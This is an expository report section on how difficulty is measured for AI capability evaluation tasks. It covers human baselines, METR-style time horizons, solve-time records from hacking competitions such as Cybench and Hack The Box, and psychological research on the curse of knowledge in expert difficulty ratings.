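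Some researchers therefore propose recording several attributes of each task, such as its value, the time a person needs with AI assistance, and the combined cost of human and AI labour. Combined cost is the most promising of these for long tasks. People could work with their usual tools, and the figure would cover projects shared by several people. It would also distinguish an expert's hour from a beginner's, since the expert charges more. But AI labour gets cheaper and better every year, so a cost from 2026 would not be comparable with one from 2027 unless evaluators priced separate sets of tasks in each period. Combined cost also doesn't show what people can do unaided, which a developer making an inability argument needs to know to judge how much a model adds.

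### Reporting a measured time

Readers need to know how a time was measured, because it depends on many choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers with a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. Developers also have to describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of comparison. If they use an expert judgement, they have to describe how they obtained it.

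*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks for a brief justification when the human result is neither a mean nor the same kind of measure as the model's result. Time-horizon studies show why this matters. METR measures a model by its success rate, which includes every failure, but measures people by how long the successful ones took. A reader told that a model completes half of all "four-hour tasks" could easily assume that skilled people complete nearly all of them in four hours, but on many of the longer tasks, most baseliners failed.

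A timed trial directly establishes that certain people completed a task in a certain time under known conditions. Even one success proves that the task is possible and gives an upper limit on the time that the fastest people of that kind need. An expert rating can't prove either. To support a claim about what is typical of a population, the trial also has to include enough of its members and count those who fail, and any claim about novices requires novice participants.

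Suppose the developer in the water company example had nine novices try one of its forty exercises. Two finish, in 5 and 11 hours, and the other seven are still stuck after two full days. METR's method would give the exercise a measured time of about 7 hours, which suggests that a novice could do it in a day. The success rate of two in nine is more useful, because a model that solves this exercise can do something most of these novices could not do in two days.

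## What do competition solve records measure?

Hacking competitions produce difficulty figures on a scale that no evaluator could afford. In March 2025, 8,129 teams registered for Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest that the company Hack The Box organises, according to Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Players call this format capture the flag, and the flag is the hidden string that a team has to find and submit. Contest records can yield three kinds of difficulty figure:

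- *First-solve time:* how long the fastest team took, usually counted from the moment the organisers released the challenge.
- *Median solve time:* the middle time among those who succeeded, counted from when each of them opened the challenge.
- *Fitted rating:* a score calculated from which contestants solved which problems.

All three count as measured difficulty because they come from real attempts. But the contestants were not recruited to represent a population and did not have to work without a break.

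### First-solve times in Cybench

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gathered 40 challenges from four competitions and measured difficulty by first-solve time. They wanted a more objective measure than the points organisers assign before a contest, which are expert ratings. The first team to solve a challenge earns prestige and often extra points or a prize, so strong teams have a reason to race.

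The researchers had to reconstruct first-solve times in different ways for different contests. Hack The Box didn't publish them, so for each challenge the researchers used the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. This leaves out any team that solved a challenge sooner but never finished the set, so the true first solve may have been earlier. For SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF, they used the times of automated announcements on a chat server.

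At the fourth contest, HKCert, one measured time depends partly on someone's difficulty rating. The organisers announced solves by hand, and they reported the first solves of a challenge called MOTP 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. Zhang and colleagues did not know when the organisers had released MOTP, but they recorded 52 minutes because a second batch of challenges had appeared after four hours and MOTP was labelled "easy". If MOTP had been available from the start, its time would be more than five times as long.

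### Why the fastest time is not a typical time

A simple model shows how far the fastest team can be from the typical one. Assume that N teams all start at once and work separately until they finish, and that the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve with spread s. Let m be the median time. The chance that every team is slower than a point z standard deviations from the middle is (1 − Φ(z))^N, where Φ(z) is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. Setting this chance to one half gives the typical fastest time:

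m × exp(s × z), where Φ(z) = 1 − 0.5^(1/N).

For 100 teams, z is −2.46. With a spread of 0.8, the fastest team takes exp(−1.97) = 0.14 of the median time, or about one seventh. If the median team takes seven hours to solve a challenge, the fastest would take about one hour.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports average solve times and standard deviations for five hacking challenges. On one of them, the mean is 1.78 hours and the standard deviation is 1.76. If solve times are log-normal, this implies a spread of about 0.8, close to the 0.78 that METR estimated for its contractors, and the other four challenges have spreads between 0.5 and 1.0. The next table shows how many times longer the median team takes than the fastest.

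| Teams | Spread 0.5 | Spread 0.8 | Spread 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 13 | 24 |
| 4,500 | 6.1 | 18 | 37 |

The first-solve time therefore also depends on the size of the contest. Cybench includes challenges from a Hack The Box contest with 4,493 teams and from GlacierCTF, which had 831. With a spread of 0.8, the same challenge would have a first-solve time about 30% shorter at the larger contest, even if the teams at both were equally good.

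Real contests break the model's assumptions, so recorded solve times can be too short or too long. Team members can work on a challenge in parallel, so a one-hour solve may represent several hours of human work. Teams also choose when to start, so some recorded times include a delay before work began. When Anthropic entered Claude in a Hack The Box contest, the person running Claude started 32 minutes late, so a challenge that Claude solved in five minutes would have been recorded as taking 37. Anthropic also ran several copies of Claude on different challenges at once, much as a human team divides the work.

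Contestants are also self-selected. They tend to enjoy these contests and practise for them, and they can choose the challenges that suit them. When Petrov and Volkov asked leading human teams how they had kept pace with AI agents, the players credited long experience as professional competitors and familiarity with the standard techniques.

For these reasons, one seventh is an illustration and can't be used as a conversion factor. Frog WAF, a Cybench challenge from SekaiCTF, has a first-solve time of five and a half hours. If all 981 registered teams had worked on it from its release, a spread of 0.8 would imply a median solve time of about 71 hours. If only 50 teams had seriously tried, the median would be about 32 hours. The first-solve time alone can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include how many teams tried.

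### Median times and the choice of expert

Hack The Box's own difficulty measure avoids the problem of late starts by timing each participant from when they first download the challenge's files or start its server until they submit the flag. The company then takes the median of these times. This is much closer to a typical time, although it includes any time the participant spends asleep or on other challenges after opening this one. The median also excludes everyone who never found the flag. At Cyber Apocalypse 2025, 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge, fewer than half of those registered, so the rest contributed no solve times.

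Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, used this measure to estimate a time horizon. They had invited developers to enter AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, where the best agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges. They then fitted a METR-style success curve using the human times from the same contest.

The text describes the result as about one hour of work for a median participant. But the graph behind that statement uses only the top 1% of human teams, for whom the horizon was 1.3 hours according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. A median participant would probably need longer than this elite group's median time to solve the same challenges.

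Petrov and Volkov recognised that their horizon estimate depends on whom they counted as an expert, since the field ranged from casual players to professionals. They recalculated the horizon for different percentiles of teams and found that the estimates "maintain a similar order of magnitude". That is good enough for a rough description of AI progress, but the estimates could still differ several-fold, which could decide whether a model passes a safety threshold.

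The estimate may also be stable because most teams that solve hard challenges are elite. Suppose 60 teams solve a hard challenge, and 50 of them are in the top 1%. Widening the group to include every team adds only ten more solve times, so the median barely changes, even if thousands of weaker teams tried and failed.

### Ratings that count failures

Ratings fitted to who solved what can use the failures as well. Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, rates contestants and problems on the same scale, much as chess organisations rate players. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. In the usual chess formula, the chance of success for a contestant with rating r on a problem with rating d is

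1/(1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

On the Codeforces rating scale, a contestant rated 400 points below a problem should solve it one time in eleven. AI benchmarks built on Codeforces, such as CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro, use this scale to compare models with human contestants.

Such a rating can distinguish challenges that have the same first-solve time. For example, two challenges might each have a first-solve time of ten minutes, but of 1,000 equally skilled teams that try both, 900 solve one and only 9 solve the other. The formula would put the two challenges about 1,200 points apart. Real cases are rarely so extreme. In the Australian contest that Irregular used to check its ratings, first-solve times and the number of solving teams mostly agreed.

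Fitting also adjusts for the strength of the contestants. Many people will solve a problem in a contest full of strong programmers, but the fit accounts for their high ratings, so the problem isn't rated as easy just because many solved it. First-solve times and medians are not adjusted this way.

The scale still describes the people who compete. Like the scale that Liu and colleagues infer from models' results, it has no units, so a rating of 1,900 is meaningful only in relation to contestants with similar ratings. Someone who has never written a program has no rating, and assigning a very low one would be a guess. The method is also harder to apply to hacking contests, because fitting requires knowing who tried and failed, and a list of solves does not distinguish a team that failed from one that never opened the challenge.

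### A six-minute horizon

First-solve times strongly affected one of the first estimates of a time horizon for hacking. In mid-2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five collections as a hobby project. Only the 40 Cybench tasks had times from real competitors, so Peters estimated the rest. He completed some of the shortest tasks by hand to calibrate himself and used a language model's help for most of the others, relying on it more as tasks grew longer and more complex. He used Cybench tasks as reference points for the 150 contest challenges from outside Cybench, so the first-solve times influenced those estimates too.

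He had hoped to collect solve times from contest websites, but most of the old pages were missing or inaccessible, and the creators of the datasets did not reply to him.

The best models in his study had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. Peters suggested that much of this gap could come from using the times of world-class hacking teams, who are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired. When a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that first-solve times are the fastest in a group, Peters agreed that this "could be a significant contributor". He also gave other possible explanations, including that hacking gives less feedback than programming and that one wrong step can ruin an attack. The models may also have done worse because they had only one attempt at each task and at most 25 actions on the hardest challenges.

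The times for 362 of the tasks, all short command-line exercises, did not come from first solves. If those times were about right and only the contest times were too short, a correction would lengthen only the contest times, and its effect on the horizon would depend on which tasks the models had failed. Multiplying the six-minute horizon by seven gives about 40 minutes, close to METR's figure, but this assumes that every task's time was too short by the same factor.

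Palisade's 1.3 hours is 13 times Peters's six minutes, although both figures describe the hacking ability of AI systems in the first half of 2025. The human times can't explain the whole difference, because Palisade's contest also had different challenges and AI agents that competing developers had tuned. A reader who knew only the two figures might draw opposite conclusions from them about whether those systems were dangerous.

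Both horizons are now out of date. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (November 2025) announced a follow-up with paid expert estimates and a check against first-solve data. By 2026, Lyptus Research had put the best models' horizon at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### From solve times to estimates of risk

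In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to connect first-solve times to real harm. They imagined a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company and must now develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

The researchers chose five Cybench tasks that covered a wide range of first-solve times and resembled an attacker's work. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that task were the hardest its language model could solve. The experts, split into two panels, had 15 minutes per task to read a description, make an estimate, discuss it within their panel and revise it. The table gives the average revised estimates of the five experts whose estimates for all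 five tasks were published.

| Hardest task the model can solve | First-solve time | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that a model able to solve nearly everything in Cybench would raise the group's chance of success to between 40% and 65%. The range is wide largely because Groups A and B disagreed, and more accurate solve times would not settle their disagreement. Experts in Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could do the harder tasks would help them a great deal. Group B replied that contest challenges are isolated puzzles, while developing malicious software involves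 many messy problems at once.

The experts also questioned whether first-solve times reflect difficulty. Unbreakable took the fastest team nearly three times as long as Network Tools, yet Group A's average estimate for it was slightly lower. One expert considered Unbreakable more tedious than creative, and another worried that its first-solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. Participants noted that a challenge can take a long time because it depends on a small piece of specialised knowledge.

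The general rise in the estimates is only weak evidence that first-solve time tracks dangerous ability, because the experts could see the times and considered the tasks in order from shortest to longest time. Some said afterwards that this had inclined them to raise their estimate at every step.

### Ranking tasks and predicting novices

AI models' results are better evidence that first-solve times rank tasks sensibly. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on Cybench without hints. Together, the models solved 8 of the 11 tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of the 29 tasks with longer times. The ranking was imperfect among the easier tasks, since every model failed a four-minute task while four models solved an 11-minute one. First-solve times are still good enough for choosing which tasks to try first or checking that a test contains a wide range of difficulty.

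The level is harder to interpret. A reader who learned in 2024 that models could solve only "11-minute tasks" might have underestimated the models, because if the fastest team took one seventh of the median time, the median team would have needed well over an hour for the same tasks. A short first-solve time shows only that one strong team solved the challenge quickly, so a model that fails the challenge has not necessarily failed at something easy. A long first-solve time is better evidence of difficulty, if good teams were working on the challenge from the start.

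Recent records may not measure human ability, because teams now use AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the median solve in a Hack The Box competition came 26 hours after the start in 2024 but 13.8 hours after it in 2026. Fifteen teams completed every challenge in 2026, up from two in 2024. The challenges, the field and the teams' preparation also changed, so the data can't separate the causes, but the best teams had made AI part of how they work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) includes prompts that tell an AI agent to complete a challenge independently, without asking its user anything. If a team used such a prompt, its recorded solve time would look ordinary. Older contests, or contests that enforce a ban on AI, are therefore better for measuring human difficulty, although AI models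 are more likely to have been trained on published solutions to older challenges.

None of these records can establish how a novice would fare. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, beginners averaged three hours on one challenge and experts averaged 37 minutes. That fivefold gap should not be treated as a general rule, because the groups were small and times were recorded only for beginners who solved the challenge. Three of the five challenges have no beginner time, either because no beginner succeeded or because none tried. Trials that recruit novices and count their failures can distinguish those explanations, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that harder challenges were very difficult for both novices and technical users.

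## Why do experts misjudge what novices find hard, and by how much?

An expert who rates how hard a task is for novices has to predict how people would do without the expert's own knowledge. Over decades of study, psychologists and economists have repeatedly found that people who know something tend to overestimate how much others know. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) called this tendency the "curse of knowledge", a name Robin Hogarth had suggested to them, and gave it a simple mathematical form.

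### A model of the curse of knowledge

Let X be a quantity to forecast, such as a company's annual earnings. An uninformed person has some information about X, I₀. An informed person has I₁, which contains all of I₀ and more. E(X|I₀) is the best forecast from I₀, and E(X|I₁) is the best forecast from I₁.

Now suppose the informed person has to predict what uninformed people will forecast. The right answer is E(X|I₀), because the uninformed can't use information they don't have. In the model of Camerer and colleagues, the informed person instead predicts

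w·E(X|I₁) + (1 − w)·E(X|I₀)

The weight w measures the strength of the curse. At w = 0, the informed person ignores the extra information completely, as they should. At w = 1, they behave as if everyone else had it.

For example, if uninformed people forecast that a company will earn $3 a share and it earns $4, someone who knows the true figure and has a w of 0.3 will guess that the uninformed forecast was 0.3 × $4 + 0.7 × $3 = $3.30. An experimenter can calculate w from that guess by dividing its distance from the uninformed forecast (30 cents) by the distance between that forecast and the truth ($1), which gives 0.3.

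The same arithmetic applies to a hacking exercise. Suppose one of the forty exercises in the water company example is a website with ten pages, one of which contains the flaw. A novice doesn't know which one, and gives each page a one-in-ten chance. The specialist who wrote the exercise knows the flaw is on the password-reset page. With a w of 0.3, the specialist will think novices give that page a chance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and will therefore expect them to look there much sooner than they will.

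### Guessing what uninformed people forecast

To test the model, Camerer and colleagues had 51 students at the Wharton business school forecast the 1980 earnings of eight real companies. The students worked from an investment report on each company and earned a dollar for every forecast within 10% of the actual figure. Better-informed people then had to guess the students' average forecasts.

The informed students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. Some guessed the uninformed group's average forecast on their own, earning a dollar for each guess within 10% of it. Others traded in two markets of nine traders each. The asset they traded paid out the uninformed group's average forecast, so anyone who overvalued it because they knew the true earnings could lose money.

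Both the guesses and the market prices generally fell between the uninformed forecast and the actual earnings, and tests on the prices ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1. Camerer and colleagues report the strength of the bias for each company, and it varied, so their experiment doesn't supply a standard value of w to use elsewhere. A control group of 31 other students, who had not seen the actual earnings, guessed the uninformed average without systematic error, which supports the explanation that knowing the earnings caused the bias.

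Thirteen of the students who guessed alone learned the true uninformed average after each guess, but they were no less biased overall than the 19 who did not. Trading cut the bias by about half, although the difference was statistically clear for only three of the eight companies. Trading seems to have helped partly because less biased traders had some idea that they were less biased and traded slightly more often.

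Such a market would be hard to use for rating evaluation tasks, because it paid traders according to what uninformed people had actually forecast. A market in task difficulty would need real novices to attempt the tasks, and their results would already give the evaluator a measured difficulty.

The informed students in the experiment also knew exactly what to ignore, a single number they had learned a few minutes earlier. A security specialist would have to set aside years of habits, many of which they no longer notice.

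### Predicting how long novices take

A 1999 study by Pamela Hinds is closer to the ratings that AI evaluators use, because it asked for time estimates. Few people owned mobile phones then, and people with different amounts of experience predicted how long novices would take to do tasks on one, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. *Essays on Consumer Learning and New Product Adoption* (Billeter, 2008) reports that experts' predictions were less accurate than those of other novices. Hinds suggested that the experts had forgotten how difficult the early stage of learning is.

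Later accounts disagree about whether the experts' estimates were too low or too high. According to OpenSesame, a supplier of online courses, the experts underestimated how long novices would take, and the error grew with expertise. But Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021), relying on another blog, reports that in what appears to be the same study, experienced salespeople's estimates were about twice the time novices actually took.

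Hinds concluded that expertise leads people to underestimate the difficulty novices face. Her explanation fits only that direction, since someone who has forgotten the hard part of learning will expect it to go quickly. The attempts to correct the experts also make sense only if their estimates were too short. In one, experts recalled their own first attempts, and in the other they read a list of common beginner problems, but neither helped. The "twice as long" figure probably comes from someone reversing a comparison, and it would be unwise to reverse it again and treat "half as long" as Hinds's result.

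The model of Camerer and colleagues can suggest how large such errors might be, though they did not apply it to working times. Times are compared as ratios, so we can assume that the curse of knowledge acts on the logarithm of the time. On that scale, an expert's prediction lies a fraction w of the way from the novice's time to the expert's own. If a novice needs R times as long as the expert, the prediction will be too short by a factor of R to the power w.

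| Novice's time divided by expert's time | Error if w = 0.3 | Error if w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6 times too short | 2.2 times too short |
| 20 | 2.5 times too short | 4.5 times too short |
| 240 | 5.2 times too short | 15 times too short |

The ratio between beginners and experts was about 5 on the hacking challenge described earlier, and it would be 240 if the expert needed four minutes and the novice 16 hours. If the model is roughly right, no single correction factor can fix a set of expert ratings, because the error is largest on tasks where expertise saves the most time.

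The expert can then also rank tasks in the wrong order. Suppose task A takes an expert 60 minutes and a novice 120, while task B takes an expert 4 minutes and a novice 200. With a w of 0.5, the expert predicts that novices will need about 85 minutes for A and 28 minutes for B. The expert would therefore rate B as easier, although it takes novices 80 minutes longer than A.

### Teachers who ranked algebra problems wrongly

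In a 2000 study, Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger asked 105 elementary, middle and high school mathematics teachers to rank problems by how difficult students would find them. The teachers tended to believe that students learn to solve symbolic equations before they can solve the same problems in words, but students often did better on the word problems.

Suppose a worker earns the same wage for each of four hours, gets a $20 bonus and takes home $80. Many students who have never studied algebra can subtract the bonus, divide by four and work out that the hourly wage is $15. The equation 4x + 20 = 80 describes the same situation, but to solve it they need to know what x and 4x mean. Mathematics teachers are so used to this notation that they see the equation as the same problem without the distracting words.

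The high-school teachers made the worst predictions and the middle-school teachers made the best. High-school teachers usually have more mathematical training, so this fits the curse of knowledge. But middle-school teachers also watch children learn algebra for the first time, and that experience could explain their better predictions regardless of how much mathematics they know.

In AI evaluations, a trade's tools are a close equivalent of the notation. A security specialist may consider a one-line command the easiest part of an exercise, while a novice spends an evening finding out which program it belongs to and how to install that program.

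### How learning removes the clues

Teachers differ in many ways besides how much they know, so a cleaner test is to teach people something and see whether their predictions get worse. Tullis and Feder (2022) did this with trivia questions in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*. They measured level error (which they call calibration) separately from order agreement (which they call resolution).

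In the first of Tullis and Feder's four experiments, 131 students answered 40 questions. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They then went through all the questions twice more. Tullis and Feder compared the estimates with the results of 100 other students who answered the same questions without feedback. Success rates ranged from 2% on the hardest question to 89% on the easiest, with an average of 44%.

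As participants learned the answers, their estimates became less accurate in both level and order. The changes were small relative to their variation between participants, with standardised effects of 0.28 for level and 0.34 for order. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 61% of participants got worse at estimating level and 63% at estimating order. The effect is modest, but participants had seen the 40 answers only a few times, in one sitting. Misspelt answers counted as wrong, which made other people's knowledge look lower than it was. This could inflate the apparent level error in every round, but it can't explain why the estimates got worse from the first round to the third.

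Tullis and Feder then examined how people made their estimates. Not knowing an answer, or needing a long time to remember it, is a useful clue that other people will struggle too. After studying, the same person can answer the hard questions as well as the easy ones, so the clue loses much of its value. Participants partly noticed this. They relied too heavily on their own experience in the first round, but with practice they reduced that reliance faster than the clue lost its value. Their estimates got noisier because they had nothing better to use instead.

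Experts may misjudge what novices find hard because they no longer have the information needed to judge it, whereas the usual explanation is that they keep assuming others think as they do. Tullis and Feder tested the two explanations by experimentally reducing people's reliance on their own knowledge, and the estimates did not improve. If they are right, telling a specialist to think like a beginner fails because it does not restore the missing information.

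Raters may be able to save some of that information by attempting the task before seeing any solution and immediately writing down where they got stuck and for how long. Their notes would preserve the clues that Tullis and Feder found useful in the first round, but only those available to someone with the rater's background. For example, a professional who installs the tools without trouble won't record that step as a difficulty.

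Long practice removes clues to a task's difficulty more thoroughly than a few rounds of trivia do. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of research on experts, describes how people begin a skill by following explicit instructions, one at a time and with effort. With repetition the steps become automatic, and experts then struggle to explain what they are doing. Experts also perceive situations differently. For example, chess masters can reproduce a board after a brief look, but only if the pieces stand where they might in a real game, because they remember familiar groups of pieces instead of single ones.

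A specialist reading a vulnerable program may recognise a familiar mistake at a glance, with no sense of having searched for it, while a novice has to examine every line. The specialist can then truthfully report that the flaw was obvious to them.

### How examiners estimate difficulty

Examination boards have long faced the same problem. To set the pass mark for a licensing exam for nurses or electricians, a board has to decide how well a candidate who is only just competent should do. Many boards use a procedure named after William Angoff, a testing specialist who described it in 1971.

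1. The board assembles a panel of judges who know the profession.
2. The judges agree on a description of a barely competent candidate, someone who just deserves to pass.
3. Each judge estimates, for every question, what share of barely competent candidates would answer it correctly.
4. The board averages the judges' estimates for each question and adds up the averages. The total is the pass mark.

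Suppose an exam has five questions, and judges estimate on average that 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of barely competent candidates will answer them correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these estimates, 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.5 questions. If the true shares are 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, the judges have ranked the questions correctly, but barely competent candidates will average only 2.5 correct answers and most of them will fail.

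Estimates can also be squeezed towards the middle. If the true shares are 95%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%, and the judges estimate 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, they again have the right order, and their average is exactly right. Yet they expect six times as many candidates to answer the hardest question as actually can. A single figure for level error would not show this mistake, which would matter a great deal to an evaluator mainly interested in the hardest tasks.

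In a 1998 study, James Impara and Barbara Plake had 26 teachers estimate how their own students would do on a science test written by the school district. This tested the judges' central skill under favourable conditions, since the teachers knew the students and the subject. Their estimates were more accurate for the whole group than for the borderline students, but not highly accurate for either. Teachers see an average class every day but have to partly imagine the borderline student, just as experts have to partly imagine the "novice" in many AI evaluations.

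The usual remedy is to show the judges how real candidates did on the questions and let them revise their estimates. This generally moves the estimates towards the results, but Brian Clauser and colleagues found in 2009 that judges may accept the results without much scrutiny. They gave judges for a medical licensing exam real results for some questions and altered results for others, and the judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases. If the judges had independently known much about how hard the questions were, they should have changed their estimates less in response to the altered results.

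When an evaluator shows raters human results for some tasks, ratings of those tasks may therefore improve only because the raters copy the results. The evaluator should also check whether seeing the results improves ratings of tasks that nobody has attempted. In the earnings experiment, learning the true answer for one company did not make people any better at guessing the answer for the next.

### Attempts to correct the error

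Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the curse of knowledge, and most of the simple ones have failed. The table combines results from several studies, including earlier work that Tullis and Feder review.

| Method | Effect on the bias | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning people about it | No reduction | Tullis and Feder |
| Telling people to focus on the other person's perspective | No reduction | Tullis and Feder |
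| Rewards and penalties in accounting decisions | No reduction | Tullis and Feder |
| Giving the right answer after each guess | No clear reduction | Camerer and colleagues |
| Recalling one's own early learning | No improvement | OpenSesame, on Hinds |
| Reading a list of beginners' common problems | No improvement | OpenSesame, on Hinds |
| Trading for money on uninformed people's real forecasts | About half | Camerer and colleagues |

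Breaking a task into smaller steps is another popular suggestion, but it may not make difficulty ratings more accurate. PBS's *The Science of Smart*, an article about teaching, advises experts to divide what they know into "microsteps" so that beginners can follow, which may well improve an explanation. But OpenSesame reports that the experts in Hinds's study divided the phone tasks into the same number of steps as beginners did. They knew what the steps were but misjudged how hard each would be to learn. Scoring every obstacle separately, as Irregular's scheme does for hacking exercises, can keep a rater from forgetting one, but the rater still has to judge how hard each obstacle is.

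Structured forms can even make experts worse at some judgements. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors did better if they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because it interfered with their usual way of looking. The doctors were diagnosing diseases, not predicting what novices would find hard, so the study is only a reason to test a rating form before trusting it.

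Averaging the estimates of several experts reduces the error that is independent between them. If ten experts made independent errors of the size that METR estimates, usually within a factor of four, the geometric mean of their estimates would have an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.55 of the true time. But the curse of knowledge biases all the experts in the same direction. If each of them tends to predict half the time that novices need, their average will be half that time too, however many experts there are. Their close agreement could also make the estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

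Discussion has the same limitation if all the participants are experts. It can help when one person has noticed an obstacle that the others missed, or has recently watched novices at work. The traders in the earnings experiment had some idea of which of them were least biased, which suggests that such people might speak up. But the traders had real money at stake and saw the true forecast after each company. A panel of raters may instead defer to its most confident or senior member, and Larrick and Feiler report that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy.

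A panel could also compare tasks in pairs. The evaluator shows a judge two tasks and asks which one more novices would fail, then fits a scale to many answers. People often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on one. But like ratings fitted to contest results, the scale has no units, so it can't be used to detect a level error. Pairwise comparison also can't correct the order when experts share a false belief about it, as the mathematics teachers did about equations.

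Evaluators might also try raters with an intermediate level of experience. Hinds found signs that these people predict novices' performance better than experts do. They understand the task and may still remember being confused by it. They can also be cheaper to hire, since students in their second year of training cost less than specialists.

Novices are not an obvious choice of rater either, because they can misjudge how quickly they will learn. Billeter ran nine experiments, using seven learning tasks, on how people predict their own progress at a new skill. In one of them, 48 people learned to trace a star while seeing it only in a mirror. They predicted their performance after reading the instructions, after two minutes of practice, and after every five-minute round. Across the experiments, people were overconfident before they tried the task, but as soon as they had tried it they became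 underconfident and expected to improve more slowly than they did. Telling them about this pattern did not correct it. A novice's estimate therefore depends on when the evaluator asks for it, and someone who has just got stuck for the first time may rate a task as harder than it will turn out to be.

### Evidence that experts can judge well

Larrick and Feiler argue that experts do develop good judgement where the subject is predictable and experience provides quick, accurate feedback. A chess player learns the result of every game, but a person who labels hacking exercises may never see a novice attempt one. Ten years of hacking could therefore give that person no practice at predicting what novices find hard. Larrick and Feiler similarly consider teaching a separate form of expertise that also needs experience.

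People who regularly see novices should then do better, as the middle-school teachers did. This could also explain why feedback failed in the earnings experiment but helps in other fields. Participants in that experiment made eight guesses about eight different companies, so they had little chance to learn a pattern, while an instructor who has run the same laboratory course for ten years has seen hundreds of beginners make the same few mistakes.

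Some biases also become weaker with expertise. Collins, in *Expertise and bias*, cites experiments in which experienced baseball card dealers avoided errors that non-experts made. Non-experts who saw two bundles separately valued ten good cards more highly than the same ten cards plus three poor ones, but dealers did not. Collins stresses that such advantages are narrow. Dealers practise valuing cards, which is a different task from predicting how a first-time buyer would value them.

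Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it, can grow with expertise. *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in which people read an essay about baseball and then tried to answer questions as if they had not read it. People who knew more about baseball were less able to do this.

Experts can also rank tasks accurately by difficulty, as Irregular's ratings of exercises from an Australian hacking contest showed. But a ranking that is accurate for contestants may not be accurate for people who have never used a command line.

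Even accurate experts tend to be overconfident. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, information-technology professionals and undergraduates answered numerical questions about the industry with ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. The professionals' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and fewer than half of either group's ranges contained the right figure. If a specialist says that a novice would need "between four and eight hours", an evaluator should assume that the real uncertainty is considerably greater.

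### From short questions to multi-hour tasks

These studies used exam questions, trivia, earnings forecasts and simple tasks on a phone. None asked experts to predict how a novice would do on a technical project that takes days. The same basic mechanism should apply to such projects, because a long task gives experts even more automatic steps to overlook. The size of the error on such projects is much harder to infer from these studies.

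Small errors in judging each step of a task could multiply into a large error about the whole task. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps, and a novice has a 70% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the novice completes the whole task 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the time. An expert who puts the chance at 85% for each step is off by 15 percentage points, which would be an unremarkable error on one exam question. But that expert will expect a success rate of 20% for the whole task, seven times too high.

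But novices on a long task, unlike people taking a trivia quiz, can search the internet, ask for help, try again after a failure, or find a way around a step that the expert considers essential. An expert who spent years learning something may not realise that a beginner can now look it up in a minute, and would then overestimate the difficulty, which is the opposite of Hinds's result. Billeter's learners also improved faster than they expected after a bad start. A week-long task may give novices plenty of time to recover in this way, which a task of a few minutes does not.

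The direction of the error is therefore less certain for long tasks than for short ones, and it probably depends on the kind of obstacle. Experts seem most likely to underestimate the difficulty of steps they perform without thinking, such as recognising that an error message is harmless or that a cell culture looks unhealthy. They may overestimate the difficulty of steps that depend on obscure but documented facts. Trials with novices on laboratory and hacking tasks can test this directly.

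Many AI evaluations ask raters how long another expert would need, which avoids the largest gap in knowledge but doesn't eliminate the curse of knowledge. Camerer and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which doctors at public discussions of medical cases thought the diseases had been easier to diagnose than they really were. They were judging the difficulty for other doctors, and the only relevant difference was that they had heard the answer. A rater who has read the solution to a hacking exercise is in the same position, even when judging its difficulty for other professionals.

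## How closely do ratings match measured difficulty on AI evaluation tasks?

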